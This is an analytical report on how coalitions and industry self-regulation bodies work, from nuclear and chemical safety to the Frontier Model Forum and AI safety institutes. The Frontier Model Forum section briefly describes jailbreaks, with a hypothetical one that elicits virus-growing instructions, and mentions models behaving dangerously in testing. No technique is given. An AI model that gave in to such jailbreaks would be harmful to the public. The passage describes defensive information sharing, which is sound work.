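Backbone support was the condition sites most often had fully in place. Stachowiak and colleagues rated 19 of the 25 backbones as mature, meaning they had dedicated and credible staff, a working leadership structure and real support for the coalition's main activities. People at all eight sites they visited called the backbone critical to their early progress, especially in building trust and commitment.

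That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because every site they visited had a backbone and much of the testimony came from insiders, including backbone staff, who are likely to think their own work mattered.

Comparing the 19 sites with mature backbones to the six with weaker ones gives limited evidence. Eight of the 19 had achieved early improvements in communication, such as greater public awareness, and none of the six had. Sites with mature backbones also tended to support more complex, cross-sector programs. But four of the six sites with weaker backbones made equity, community feedback and empowerment a priority, compared with five of the 19. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about one time in ten, so this is only a hint that a strong central staff and community power can conflict.

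Money is the main obstacle. The visited sites reported that backbone funding was scarce, that most grants were too short for multi-year planning, and that shortages could make partners compete for the same money. Wolff explains that grant-makers want to fund programs, but few want to fund staff and running costs. Very few of the hundreds of coalitions he had worked with could afford any paid leadership, let alone a $100,000-a-year backbone. If he is right, a group of coalitions in which three quarters have mature backbones is unusually well funded, and its results may not apply to a typical coalition.

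### Three ways to govern a network

A coalition can also do without a backbone. *Modes of Network Governance*, an influential 2008 article by Provan and Kenis, distinguishes three ways to run a network. The members can run it together (shared governance), one member can run it (lead organization), or a separate body created for the purpose can run it (network administrative organization).

Size matters because of the number of relationships that someone has to maintain. If every member deals directly with every other, a network with n members has

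n × (n − 1) / 2

relationships. Eight members have 28, which a few phone calls a week could keep up. The average coalition in the Northwestern study had 35 members and would have 595. The largest had 102 and would have 5,151. With a coordinator in the middle, each member needs only one relationship, so the number grows no faster than the membership.

Provan and Kenis argue that the best form of network governance depends on trust, size, agreement on goals and the skills the network needs.

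| Form | Where it should work best | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shared governance | Few members, who trust each other and agree on goals | Decisions are slow, and large groups become unmanageable |
| Lead organization | A moderate number of members, who trust the leader more than each other | The leader puts its own interests first, and others lose interest |
| Separate administrative body | Many members and a need for specialist skills | It costs money, and members may leave the work to its staff |

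Collective impact, with its separate staff, comes closest to the third form. But in practice a member organization often houses the staff, as the local United Way did in Milwaukee, and the coalition then works more like one with a lead organization.

The table is better read as hypotheses than as established findings. *Modes of network governance revisited*, by van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues, reviewed 184 studies that built on the 2008 article. It confirmed that no one form is best, but found that researchers still lack systematic evidence on which form works under which conditions. More than three quarters of the studies looked at a network at a single point in time, and 77 examined only one case. This evidence is too limited to tell whether a form of governance caused a network to succeed or successful networks tend to adopt it.

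### Governance in Northwestern's 26 coalitions

The Northwestern study is one of the few to compare how coalitions are governed with outcomes they did not report themselves. Charitable foundations or federated charities such as United Way ran 12 of the 26 coalitions that Shumate and colleagues studied. Government agencies ran six, community nonprofits another six, and colleges or universities two. Founders usually kept control, going on to manage the coalition in 20 of the 26 cases.

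Shumate and colleagues found centralized governance in none of the combinations of features that went with success and in four of the six that went with failure. Those four covered ten coalitions. This is limited evidence against strong backbones because it largely repeats the study's main finding, that coalitions following the collective impact model did worse. The researchers treated a coalition as leaning toward centralized if it had even one or two of four features: a strong lead agency, a clear top-down structure, structured funding, and a common agenda. A common agenda is also one of the five conditions of collective impact, so centralized coalitions were likely to look worse too, and the study cannot show which feature was responsible.

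The findings about size fit Provan and Kenis's theory better. In less poor communities, the three successful coalitions that shared decisions each had fewer than 14 member organizations. In Grinnell, the members discuss any new direction, and then a task force or a partner carries it out. Partner organizations run the programs with little help from the center.

Four successful coalitions combined learning with coordinated services. They included larger coalitions such as Hartford's, with 20 member organizations, and Dayton's, with 55. Dayton's coalition gave preschool teachers coaches, and more children then arrived ready for kindergarten. For these four, it did not matter whether governance was centralized. Two of the three successes in poorer communities were among these four. Small coalitions in poor communities tended to fail.

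In a summary for Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, Shumate advised that small communities with some resources can simply bring organizations together to add missing programs, while larger or poorer ones need to invest in learning and coordination. The advice is sensible, but it rests on only eight successes.

The third success in a poor community, Voyage in Wilmington, North Carolina, combined a backbone with shared power. It began as a United Way initiative, and its backbone later became an independent nonprofit whose staff support the 36 members. Community councils, committees and a youth advisory board direct the work. In one version of the analysis, Voyage was the only success of its kind, so it shows that the design can work but not how often it does.

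### When the funder or the biggest member is the backbone

A funder that acts as the backbone can pay the staff from its own budget, and chief executives tend to accept its invitations. But the other members may depend on it for grants, so they have reason to agree with it in meetings and to make their numbers look good. Carson's worry is most acute here, because the organization that hears members' complaints also decides on their next grant.

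A funder can have much the same influence without running the backbone. In a comment on a Stanford Social Innovation Review article, the Greater Cincinnati Foundation's former chief executive recalled that the foundation had helped create six backbone organizations, including StrivePartnership, over more than a decade. In 2012 it built a five-year initiative around them. It had also adopted Strive's report card as its own measure of progress in education. A foundation that helps set up a coalition and then judges its own grants by the coalition's figures has little reason to ask whether those figures make both look more successful than they are.

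Funders do not always use this power against the people critics want to protect. At at least one of the 25 sites that Stachowiak and colleagues studied, a major funder, rather than the members, pushed to take up equity.

When a large member is the backbone, it may compete with the organizations it is supposed to coordinate. It sees their data, helps write the plan and often applies for the grants that fund the plan. In Nashville, the backbone and the school district won a grant together and used it to reorganize high schools. That served the coalition's goal, and partners had little cause to object because the coalition existed to support the district. If several members had offered rival programs, the one serving as backbone could have directed money toward its own.

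No study has compared coalitions run by funders or dominant members with similar ones with independent backbones. The Northwestern team recorded who ran each coalition but left this out of its analysis of which factors were associated with success. The best available guidance comes from Stachowiak and colleagues, who advise funders that they may not be the right ones to choose the backbone and suggest that members choose it together. It would also help if members could replace the backbone's staff and if several sources paid for them, because a backbone that gets its whole budget from one organization will find it hard to publish figures that embarrass that organization.

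## Do coalitions work when the members are companies that cause the risk?

When coalition members cause the risk themselves, they usually pay the coalition's staff, sit on its board and supply its data, and many improvements cost them money. Some industries still try self-regulation, in which companies set and enforce their own rules. Others use a multi-stakeholder initiative, a voluntary body in which companies and civil society groups, sometimes with governments or academics, jointly set standards for company conduct.

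Companies have a reason to cooperate, because one company's accident can bring lawsuits, boycotts and new laws down on all of them. But *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that the consequences of a failure often fall on the whole industry, which tempts each company to let the others pay for prevention.

Suppose twenty companies split equally the $1 billion cost of an accident at any one of them. One company could cut the yearly chance of an accident by 5 percentage points by spending $10 million a year. This would save the group an expected $50 million a year, but the company's own share of that saving would be only $2.5 million, so it would be tempted not to spend the money.

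Gain to the industry = 0.05 × $1 billion = $50 million

Gain to the company = $50 million / 20 = $2.5 million

The spending is well worth it for the industry but loses the company $7.5 million, so the company doesn't do it. It would spend the money if an insurer or regulator made neglect cost it another $8 million a year. Coalitions in aviation, nuclear power, chemicals and technology have relied on very different kinds of pressure to close this gap between company and industry interests.

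### Airlines and aircraft makers

Since 1997, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) has brought together the companies that build and fly airliners in the United States, the pilots' unions and the government. CAST's overview lists Boeing, Airbus, the engine makers, several airline associations and the nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation among its members. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines, is also a member. CAST aimed to cut the US fatal accident rate by 80 percent by 2007.

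Specialists from the member organizations study past accidents, work out the events that led to each one, and list changes that could have prevented it. They then rank the changes by how much risk each would remove and how hard it would be to carry out. For example, suppose a quarter of all risk comes from crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground, a warning device prevents 80 percent of those crashes, and airlines fit it on planes that make 90 percent of flights. The device would then remove roughly 18 percent of all risk.

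Risk removed = 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.18, or 18 percent

Accidents are now too rare for the team to learn enough from them alone, so it also looks for hazards in data from ordinary flights, as the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* describes. Airline employees report problems, including their own mistakes, under programs that generally protect them from punishment for honest errors. Airlines also pool flight recorder data with identifying details removed. According to NHTSA (2016), the US road safety agency, voluntary reports have improved training and maintenance in aviation.

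CAST cannot punish an airline that ignores its advice, but the FAA can turn the advice into law. The team made terrain-warning equipment one of its first recommendations, and in 2000 the FAA ordered airlines to install it by 2005.

The FAA, a member of CAST, reports that the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell 83 percent from 1998 to 2008. CAST won the Collier Trophy, a leading aviation award, for that record. The Air Transport Association, an airline group that also belonged to CAST, nominated it and called the original goal "quite a stretch", according to NASA, another member.

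The 83 percent figure measures something slightly different from the original goal. The team promised a lower rate of fatal accidents by 2007, and the FAA reported a lower fatality risk by 2008. Safety researchers usually define fatality risk as the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight will die. A crash that kills two of 100 passengers counts as one fatal accident, the same as a crash that kills everyone, but it adds far less to fatality risk.

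The FAA credits the fall to the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Flying also became safer in the rest of the world. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculated in 2020 that the worldwide risk of death roughly halved, from one passenger per 1.3 million boardings in 1988–1997 to one per 2.7 million in 1998–2007. So some of the American improvement would probably have happened without CAST. The worldwide figure is an imperfect comparison, though, because Boeing and Airbus sell the same aircraft everywhere, and some of the team's ideas spread with those aircraft.

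The FAA's next target was a further 50 percent cut between 2010 and 2025, or about 4.5 percent a year, compared with 16 percent before. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board found 15,214 occasions since October 2021 on which a helicopter and an airliner near that airport had come within a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The data already showed the danger, but nobody had moved the helicopter route that ran under the airliners' approach.

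The best evidence for CAST concerns particular hazards. The FAA says that crashes into terrain, along with several other traditional causes of accidents, have virtually disappeared, and it is easy to see how a terrain warning prevents a crash by prompting the pilot to pull up. But the FAA required the warning equipment, so no one can tell how much of the improvement is due to the coalition rather than the regulator.

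### Nuclear power plants

In 1979, after a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). All 22 companies currently licensed to build or run commercial nuclear plants in the country are members. The board is made up of chief executives from these companies and INPO's own chief executive. A council of 10 to 15 outsiders, such as scientists and educators, gives advice.

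INPO sends teams of its staff and experienced people from other plants to inspect each site. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, put the interval between inspections at about 17 months. The inspectors judge the plant against standards of excellence that often go beyond the law, and INPO gives it a numerical score. INPO also tracks shutdowns, radiation doses and industrial accidents, and accredits training programs.

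Members must keep the reports confidential. The reports also go to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities set up, and the results affect premiums. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can read the reports, but the public can't.

If a plant does badly and its managers fail to respond, INPO's chief executive contacts the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, its board of directors. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership. This is INPO's own account, published in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* in May 2026. James Ellis, who used to run INPO, lists tough language, grades, industry pressure and insurance rates among the reasons INPO works.

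The political scientist Joseph Rees gave the classic account in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. The title comes from INPO's founding chairman, who told him that after Three Mile Island "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", because an accident anywhere could close everyone's plants. Rees thought that this shared risk made peer pressure work. When chief executives learned in front of their peers that their plants had scored badly, they had a strong reason to fix them.

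Rees also found that peer pressure had limits. INPO criticized the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the chairman and president left in 1988. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" because INPO seldom needed the NRC to act but depended on utilities knowing that the NRC could.

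If INPO learns that a company has broken federal safety rules, it has a formal duty to tell the company to report the violation, and to make sure the NRC is told if the company doesn't report it. Under the rules GAO described, NRC inspectors had to read each INPO report but could not keep copies or base enforcement on the reports.

GAO found that INPO's secrecy could still leave the public uninformed. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One notice would have covered badly adjusted relief valves at three plants. The utilities learned about the valves, but people living near the plants may not have. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had done.

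INPO officials told GAO that publishing the reports would make plant staff less frank and push utilities to protect their public image instead of aiming for excellence. This is Goodhart's law applied to safety ratings. The concern is reasonable, but it is a better reason to keep interviews and draft findings private than to hide a valve problem that inspectors have confirmed.

INPO's results look good. It reports that the typical plant now produces more than 93 percent of its maximum output, and that radiation doses and industrial accidents are near record lows. But emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, and INPO admits that its goal of halving serious events from their 2021 level is "proving to be challenging". *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites MIT research from 1998 that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected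 shutdowns and more time at full power.

But no utility stayed out of INPO, so there is no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities already wanted to avoid shutdowns because they are expensive. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a cavity almost through the reactor's steel lid, despite more than 20 years of inspections by INPO and the NRC. INPO probably made plants safer, since its inspections are demanding and carry consequences, but nobody has measured by how much.

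### Chemical plants

The chemical industry also acted after a disaster. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a program called Responsible Care and required every member to take part. The program had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices on matters such as process safety, pollution prevention and emergency planning.

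The codes specified what kinds of programs companies should run but set no limits on their plants' emissions. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled nobody by the time of the first large evaluation, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for this weak enforcement, since it limits how far competitors can punish one another.

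Responsible Care is easier to evaluate than INPO because most chemical companies never joined. King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal record of the toxic chemicals that individual plants emit. They followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 and weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were. Then they scored each plant against others like it:

Relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size in that line of business

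Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. They may have joined to hide their pollution or to get help reducing it. Either way, if the program worked, members should have improved faster than non-members, because dirty plants have the easiest improvements left to make. King and Lenox found that members' relative emissions improved more slowly.

That result weakened when they allowed for lasting differences between companies that their data didn't capture. The estimated effect was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This method compares each company with itself over time, so the estimate depends only on companies that joined or left, and there were few of them. Membership rose from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox concluded that the program had probably not helped and were cautious about saying that it had hurt.

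Over the same decade the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50 percent, which the association could cite as progress. Lenox attributed the gains mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). An industry spokesman replied that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and accounted more directly for companies choosing whether to join. It used instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a company joins but have no other effect on the plant under study. For example, if regulators in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, but the pressure doesn't directly affect Dow's plant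 in Louisiana. The method fails if Dow copies the New Jersey improvements in Louisiana.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline. The size of this effect is uncertain. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, measured pollution per employee in a slightly smaller sample. It found no average change in most of its analyses and an increase of 7 to 9 percent in a few. Neither version of the paper found that the program reduced pollution on average.

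The same two researchers reached a more favorable conclusion about safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied accidents that killed at least one person or put three in the hospital. They estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 such accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a 69.3 percent reduction. A second method, which matched each member plant with a similar non-member, gave an estimate of only 0.66 a year per 100 plants.

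The larger figure, a 69 percent reduction in accidents, is hard to believe. Slides for Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* show that member plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, while non-members had 1.12. The 69 percent figure depends on an estimate that members would have had 4.31 without the program, nearly four times the rate at other plants. Members did run bigger and more hazardous plants, but probably not hazardous enough to explain a gap that large.

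They also estimated that, without Responsible Care, member plants would have had 6.70 accidents per 100 plants a year that involved process safety or breaches of the program's codes. This is inconsistent with their estimate of 4.31 for accidents of every kind, since a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Both estimates were statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and the estimated effect on fatal accidents was not significant.

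The matching estimate is more plausible. By that estimate, members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants and would have had 2.25 without the program, a reduction of a little under a third. The researchers valued this smaller effect at $180 million a year, but they assumed an average accident does $26 million of property damage. Many accidents in the data may have done far less, since a single fatal fall would count as an accident.

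### Why accidents and pollution may have moved differently

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast to financial incentives. A plant explosion costs its owner directly, through damage, lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Many of the pollutants in the federal inventory were legal to emit, so a company that cut them often gained nothing. Preventing accidents can also cost less than cutting emissions, which usually means redesigning a process or buying equipment. Managers can prevent some accidents by paying attention, running safety audits and correcting bad habits, and workers cooperate because they are the ones who get hurt.

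Responsible Care was well suited to the cheaper task of making safety a higher priority for busy executives. Chief executives signed annual safety reports, and at regional meetings the leaders of the better companies pressed those that were behind to improve. These measures are unlikely to persuade a company to spend millions on a new scrubber that its rivals won't buy.

This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it directly. The two results may also differ because the researchers used different instruments. The accident study's instrument was the share of a company's emissions that federal law already required it to control. Companies with a high share could join at little extra cost, since they had to cut that pollution anyway. If the new pollution equipment led some plants to modernize and become safer, the researchers would have credited Responsible Care with the improvement.

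Critics had proposed outside checks to fix the program's weakness, and from 2005 the association required every member to obtain certification from an independent auditor. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants inside and outside the program before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants, though serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. A likely reason for both results is that an auditor can confirm that a company has a management system without requiring it to pollute less.

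### Technology companies and civil society

A multi-stakeholder initiative gives some outsiders seats on its board. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors, after years of criticism over what technology companies had done for the Chinese government. Its members now also include telephone companies and equipment makers. All members commit to principles on freedom of expression and privacy, according to the GNI's *Public Assessment Report* (2023). In practice, the principles mostly concern what a company does when a government orders it to remove speech or hand over a user's data.

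Every two to three years, an accredited assessor reviews the documents of each company in the Global Network Initiative (GNI) and interviews its employees. The company can correct factual errors and suggest redactions before anyone else sees the assessor's report. A group drawn from GNI's membership then makes an initial judgment, and the board decides whether the company is making a "good faith effort" to put the principles into practice and is getting better at it. This test, set out in GNI's *Assessment Toolkit* (2025), judges effort and improvement, so a company that starts from a low level can pass.

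Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* reports that the board found all the companies in that cycle had met the test, and that it recommended improvements. The board describes the information it relied on as largely confidential. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech telecom companies make progress implementing the GNI principles* reports that in an earlier cycle the board assessed 11 companies, including Facebook, Google and Vodafone, and made five recommendations to four of them.

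The assessments may well improve how companies handle government demands, since each company has to show its procedures to human rights groups that understand them. But outsiders can't check whether they do, because GNI doesn't publish the full reports, and no one has counted how many users it has protected from censorship or surveillance. When every company in a cycle passes, the results also don't help users choose between them.

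GNI has lost a prominent member over secrecy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, left in October 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of surveillance by the US National Security Agency. It objected that the companies could not speak freely, even inside GNI, about what the government was making them do.

The broadest criticism of such bodies came from MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that spent a decade examining 40 of them in industries from clothing to mining. Its report, *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), covers initiatives that have a multi-stakeholder governing body, international standards that affect human rights, and a way of checking that members comply, such as monitoring or a complaints procedure. GNI fits that description. MSI Integrity concluded that the initiatives had failed to protect people from corporate abuses. It called for more effective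 regulation, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *MSI Integrity report finds corporate oversight initiatives fail* (2020).

In a blog series published by MSI Integrity with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, Christie Miedema of the Clean Clothes Campaign argued for agreements that legally bind clothing brands. The leading example is the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which brands and unions signed after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. The Accord published its inspection results, and the unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke its promises.

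Another contribution to *Rethinking MSIs*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argued that it was too soon to abandon these initiatives and that Covid-19 had exposed serious weaknesses in national and global governance. Those weaknesses are a problem for MSI Integrity's remedy, because effective regulation needs a government that is able and willing to regulate. MSI Integrity's decade of research is good evidence that abuses continued under these initiatives, but it had no comparison to show whether there would have been more abuses without them.

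### Sanctions, regulators, secrecy and reputation

| | Aviation (CAST) | Nuclear (INPO) | Chemicals (Responsible Care) | Technology (GNI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to a member that does badly | Nothing from the team itself | Pressure on its chief executive and board, higher premiums, possible suspension | Peer pressure; no expulsions by 2000 | Recommendations from the board |
| Regulator in the background | FAA belongs to the team and can make its advice law | NRC can shut a plant and its inspectors can read INPO's reports | Federal agencies regulate plants but play no part in the program | None enforces the principles, and governments make many of the demands |
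| Who sees a member's results | Pooled data, without names | Utilities, their insurer and NRC inspectors | The association, though the government publishes each plant's emissions | GNI's reviewers and board |
| How far one member's failure hurts the others | A great deal | A great deal | A great deal after Bhopal | Probably less |
| Evidence of effect | Large fall in risk, no comparison group | Good safety record, no comparison group | No reduction in pollution, perhaps fewer accidents | No measure of effects on users |

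King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation needs explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who know how a company is performing and don't depend on it. INPO comes closest to this, through the NRC and, to a lesser extent, the insurer, which the utilities own. After 2005, outsiders could check on companies in Responsible Care, but the companies apparently faced too little pressure, and little changed.

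Yet CAST has no sanctions of its own, and aviation has the most impressive record of the four. This is probably because airlines lose heavily when a plane crashes, so they need information about what to fix more than they need threats. The chemical results fit this explanation, with some sign of progress on accidents that cost the company money and none on pollution that mostly harmed its neighbors. Sanctions therefore matter most where the harm a company causes falls mostly on others. This pattern comes from only four cases, which differ in many other ways. Nuclear utilities, for instance, were few and faced little competition when they founded INPO.

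People designing new coalitions also care whether a regulator is involved. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered an oil industry body based on INPO, but only in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). GNI's position is harder than a safety body's because the government that could enforce its standards may be the one asking a company to break them.

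All four coalitions keep most information about individual members from the public, so confidentiality alone can't explain why some appear to have done better. But it does affect whether anyone can tell how well a coalition has done. Researchers could test Responsible Care only because federal law made each plant report its emissions. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

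A shared reputation can lead companies to join a coalition, but it may also reward them for looking safe. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Michael Barnett and Andrew King measured how much an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others over the next five days. Before Bhopal, a typical accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their value. The loss was about 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible afterward.

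So investors stopped punishing the whole industry for one company's accident, even though members' pollution had not improved faster than anyone else's. Members may have earned some of this confidence by handling accidents better and being more open with local communities. But once the program had repaired the industry's reputation, companies had less reason to clean up. Unlike the fish stock in a shared lake, a shared reputation can recover through publicity alone, even if the danger remains.

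Nobody could test the effect of the two coalitions with the best safety records. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in their draft that in concentrated industries nearly every company tends to join such a program at the same time, leaving no one to compare them with. Responsible Care looks worse partly because researchers could compare its members with companies outside it. The evidence that weak programs fail is therefore stronger than the evidence that strong ones work.

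INPO may soon provide a better test, because some new reactor companies are holding back from joining. Of nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers by April 2026, Camacho reports. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit. Insurance may eventually bring such companies in, since insurers refer to INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, which its chair justifies partly by the strength of the industry's own safety culture, though INPO built much of that culture while utilities knew the NRC was watching.

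## Which coalitions coordinate on AI safety, and what do they do?

Several bodies coordinate on AI safety, but none inspects and scores its members as INPO does for nuclear plants. The largest AI companies warn each other about threats through the Frontier Model Forum. Companies and civil society groups write guidance together in the Partnership on AI, and governments compare test methods in a network of AI safety institutes. Companies have also signed pledges in Seoul and at the White House. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further and agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices.

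### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to reduce the risks of the most advanced AI models and support industry standards, as The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023) reported. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum's list of announcements shows no new members since. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Chinese developers are not members.

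The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that its member companies fund and govern, with a small staff under an executive director, Chris Meserole. Academics, governments and civil society groups have no vote. The founding companies and several philanthropists also set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for outside researchers.

In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to voluntarily share information about the risks of frontier AI. Settling the scope with the companies' technical experts and lawyers took about a year, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Its *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model's defenses, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). Threats are attempts by outsiders to break into models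 or tamper with them. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

If one company finds a jailbreak that gets its model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the same jailbreak often works on other companies' models. A private warning lets those companies fix their models before the jailbreak spreads. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 describes a working system for sharing such warnings, which covers chemical, biological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats.

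The best-known use of the Forum so far protects the members' business as well as the public. According to *Frontier Model Forum*, a business blog post that cites Bloomberg, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said in April 2026 that they were sharing ways to detect Chinese companies that train models on the outputs of American models (distillation). All three lose money when someone copies their models, so they have a strong reason to cooperate. A company has much less reason to tell its rivals that its own model behaved dangerously in testing. Members can withhold such results without breaking any rule, and outsiders can't tell when they do.

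In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued against confusing information sharing with incident reporting, because a system that tries to do both may be too broad to act on or too narrow for oversight. The distinction is sound, since engineers who need to fix a flaw immediately and regulators who want to know how it arose need different details. But private sharing can also crowd out public reporting, as INPO's private warnings to nuclear utilities sometimes did.

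### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI has a much broader membership. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and it now has more than 100 partners, including nonprofits, universities and news organizations. It is a nonprofit funded by philanthropic and corporate donations, and it spends 79 percent of its budget on programs, research and policy, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In May 2026 it announced a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, a fund that pools money from several philanthropies (Partnership on AI, 2026).

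Partnership on AI added 13 partners in 2025 and set up a European steering committee. In October 2026 it added eight more partners that work on mental health and well-being. Safety is one of its subjects, along with jobs, business use of AI and people's relationships with chatbots.

The Partnership on AI mainly produces guidance, which members can ignore without losing their membership. The encyclopedia article *Partnership on AI* describes a project on how to document machine learning systems, a report on when to publish risky research, and a 2023 framework for companies that make or distribute synthetic images, audio and video. The Partnership also helped start the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did.

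Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It wrote that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, and that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted an outright ban on technologies such as facial recognition for mass surveillance, a ban the Partnership did not support.

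Access Now's resignation from the Partnership resembles the Electronic Frontier Foundation's departure from the Global Network Initiative, though the Foundation left over secrecy and Access Now over influence. One resignation can't show that the Partnership has no effect, and other civil society groups stayed. But nobody has measured whether companies behave differently because they belong, so Access Now's account is some of the most direct evidence from an insider.

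### The network of AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The meeting brought together the institutes, or equivalent offices, of the European Union and nine countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

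Each government pays for its own institute. Britain's had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, while some members had only a few people working on AI safety. The network has no large budget or staff of its own. The United States chaired it at first, and Britain took over as coordinator in December 2025.

The network's main activity is joint testing, in which several institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare results. They began with a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 before the San Francisco meeting. Later exercises covered model safeguards in ten languages and the behavior of AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using software. Results can differ because of small choices, such as how testers translate a question or who grades the answer. Finding these differences matters because a safety score is of little use if it depends on which laboratory produced it.

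In December 2025 the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February, and the United States had renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. The Trump administration disliked the word "safety", which it associated with regulation and censorship. The new name also describes the network more accurately, because its members agree on how to measure models but have never agreed on what to do when a model scores badly. They can't penalize each other, and most have no legal power over companies. The exception is the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act.

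### The American consortium and testing agreements

The US institute also has a cross-sector coalition at home, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which started in February 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities, nonprofits and local governments. Members sign a research agreement with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, and contribute expertise to working groups on topics such as testing for dangerous capabilities and labeling synthetic content. The government holds most of the power in the consortium. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent members new instructions that dropped "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them and asked them to reduce "ideological bias".

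Testing agreements matter more because they give the government access to the models themselves. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let the US institute examine major new models before and after release. American and British testers then jointly examined a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published their findings. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it had given outside testers both early and near-final versions of its o3 model. It named the two governments' institutes among the testers it worked with.

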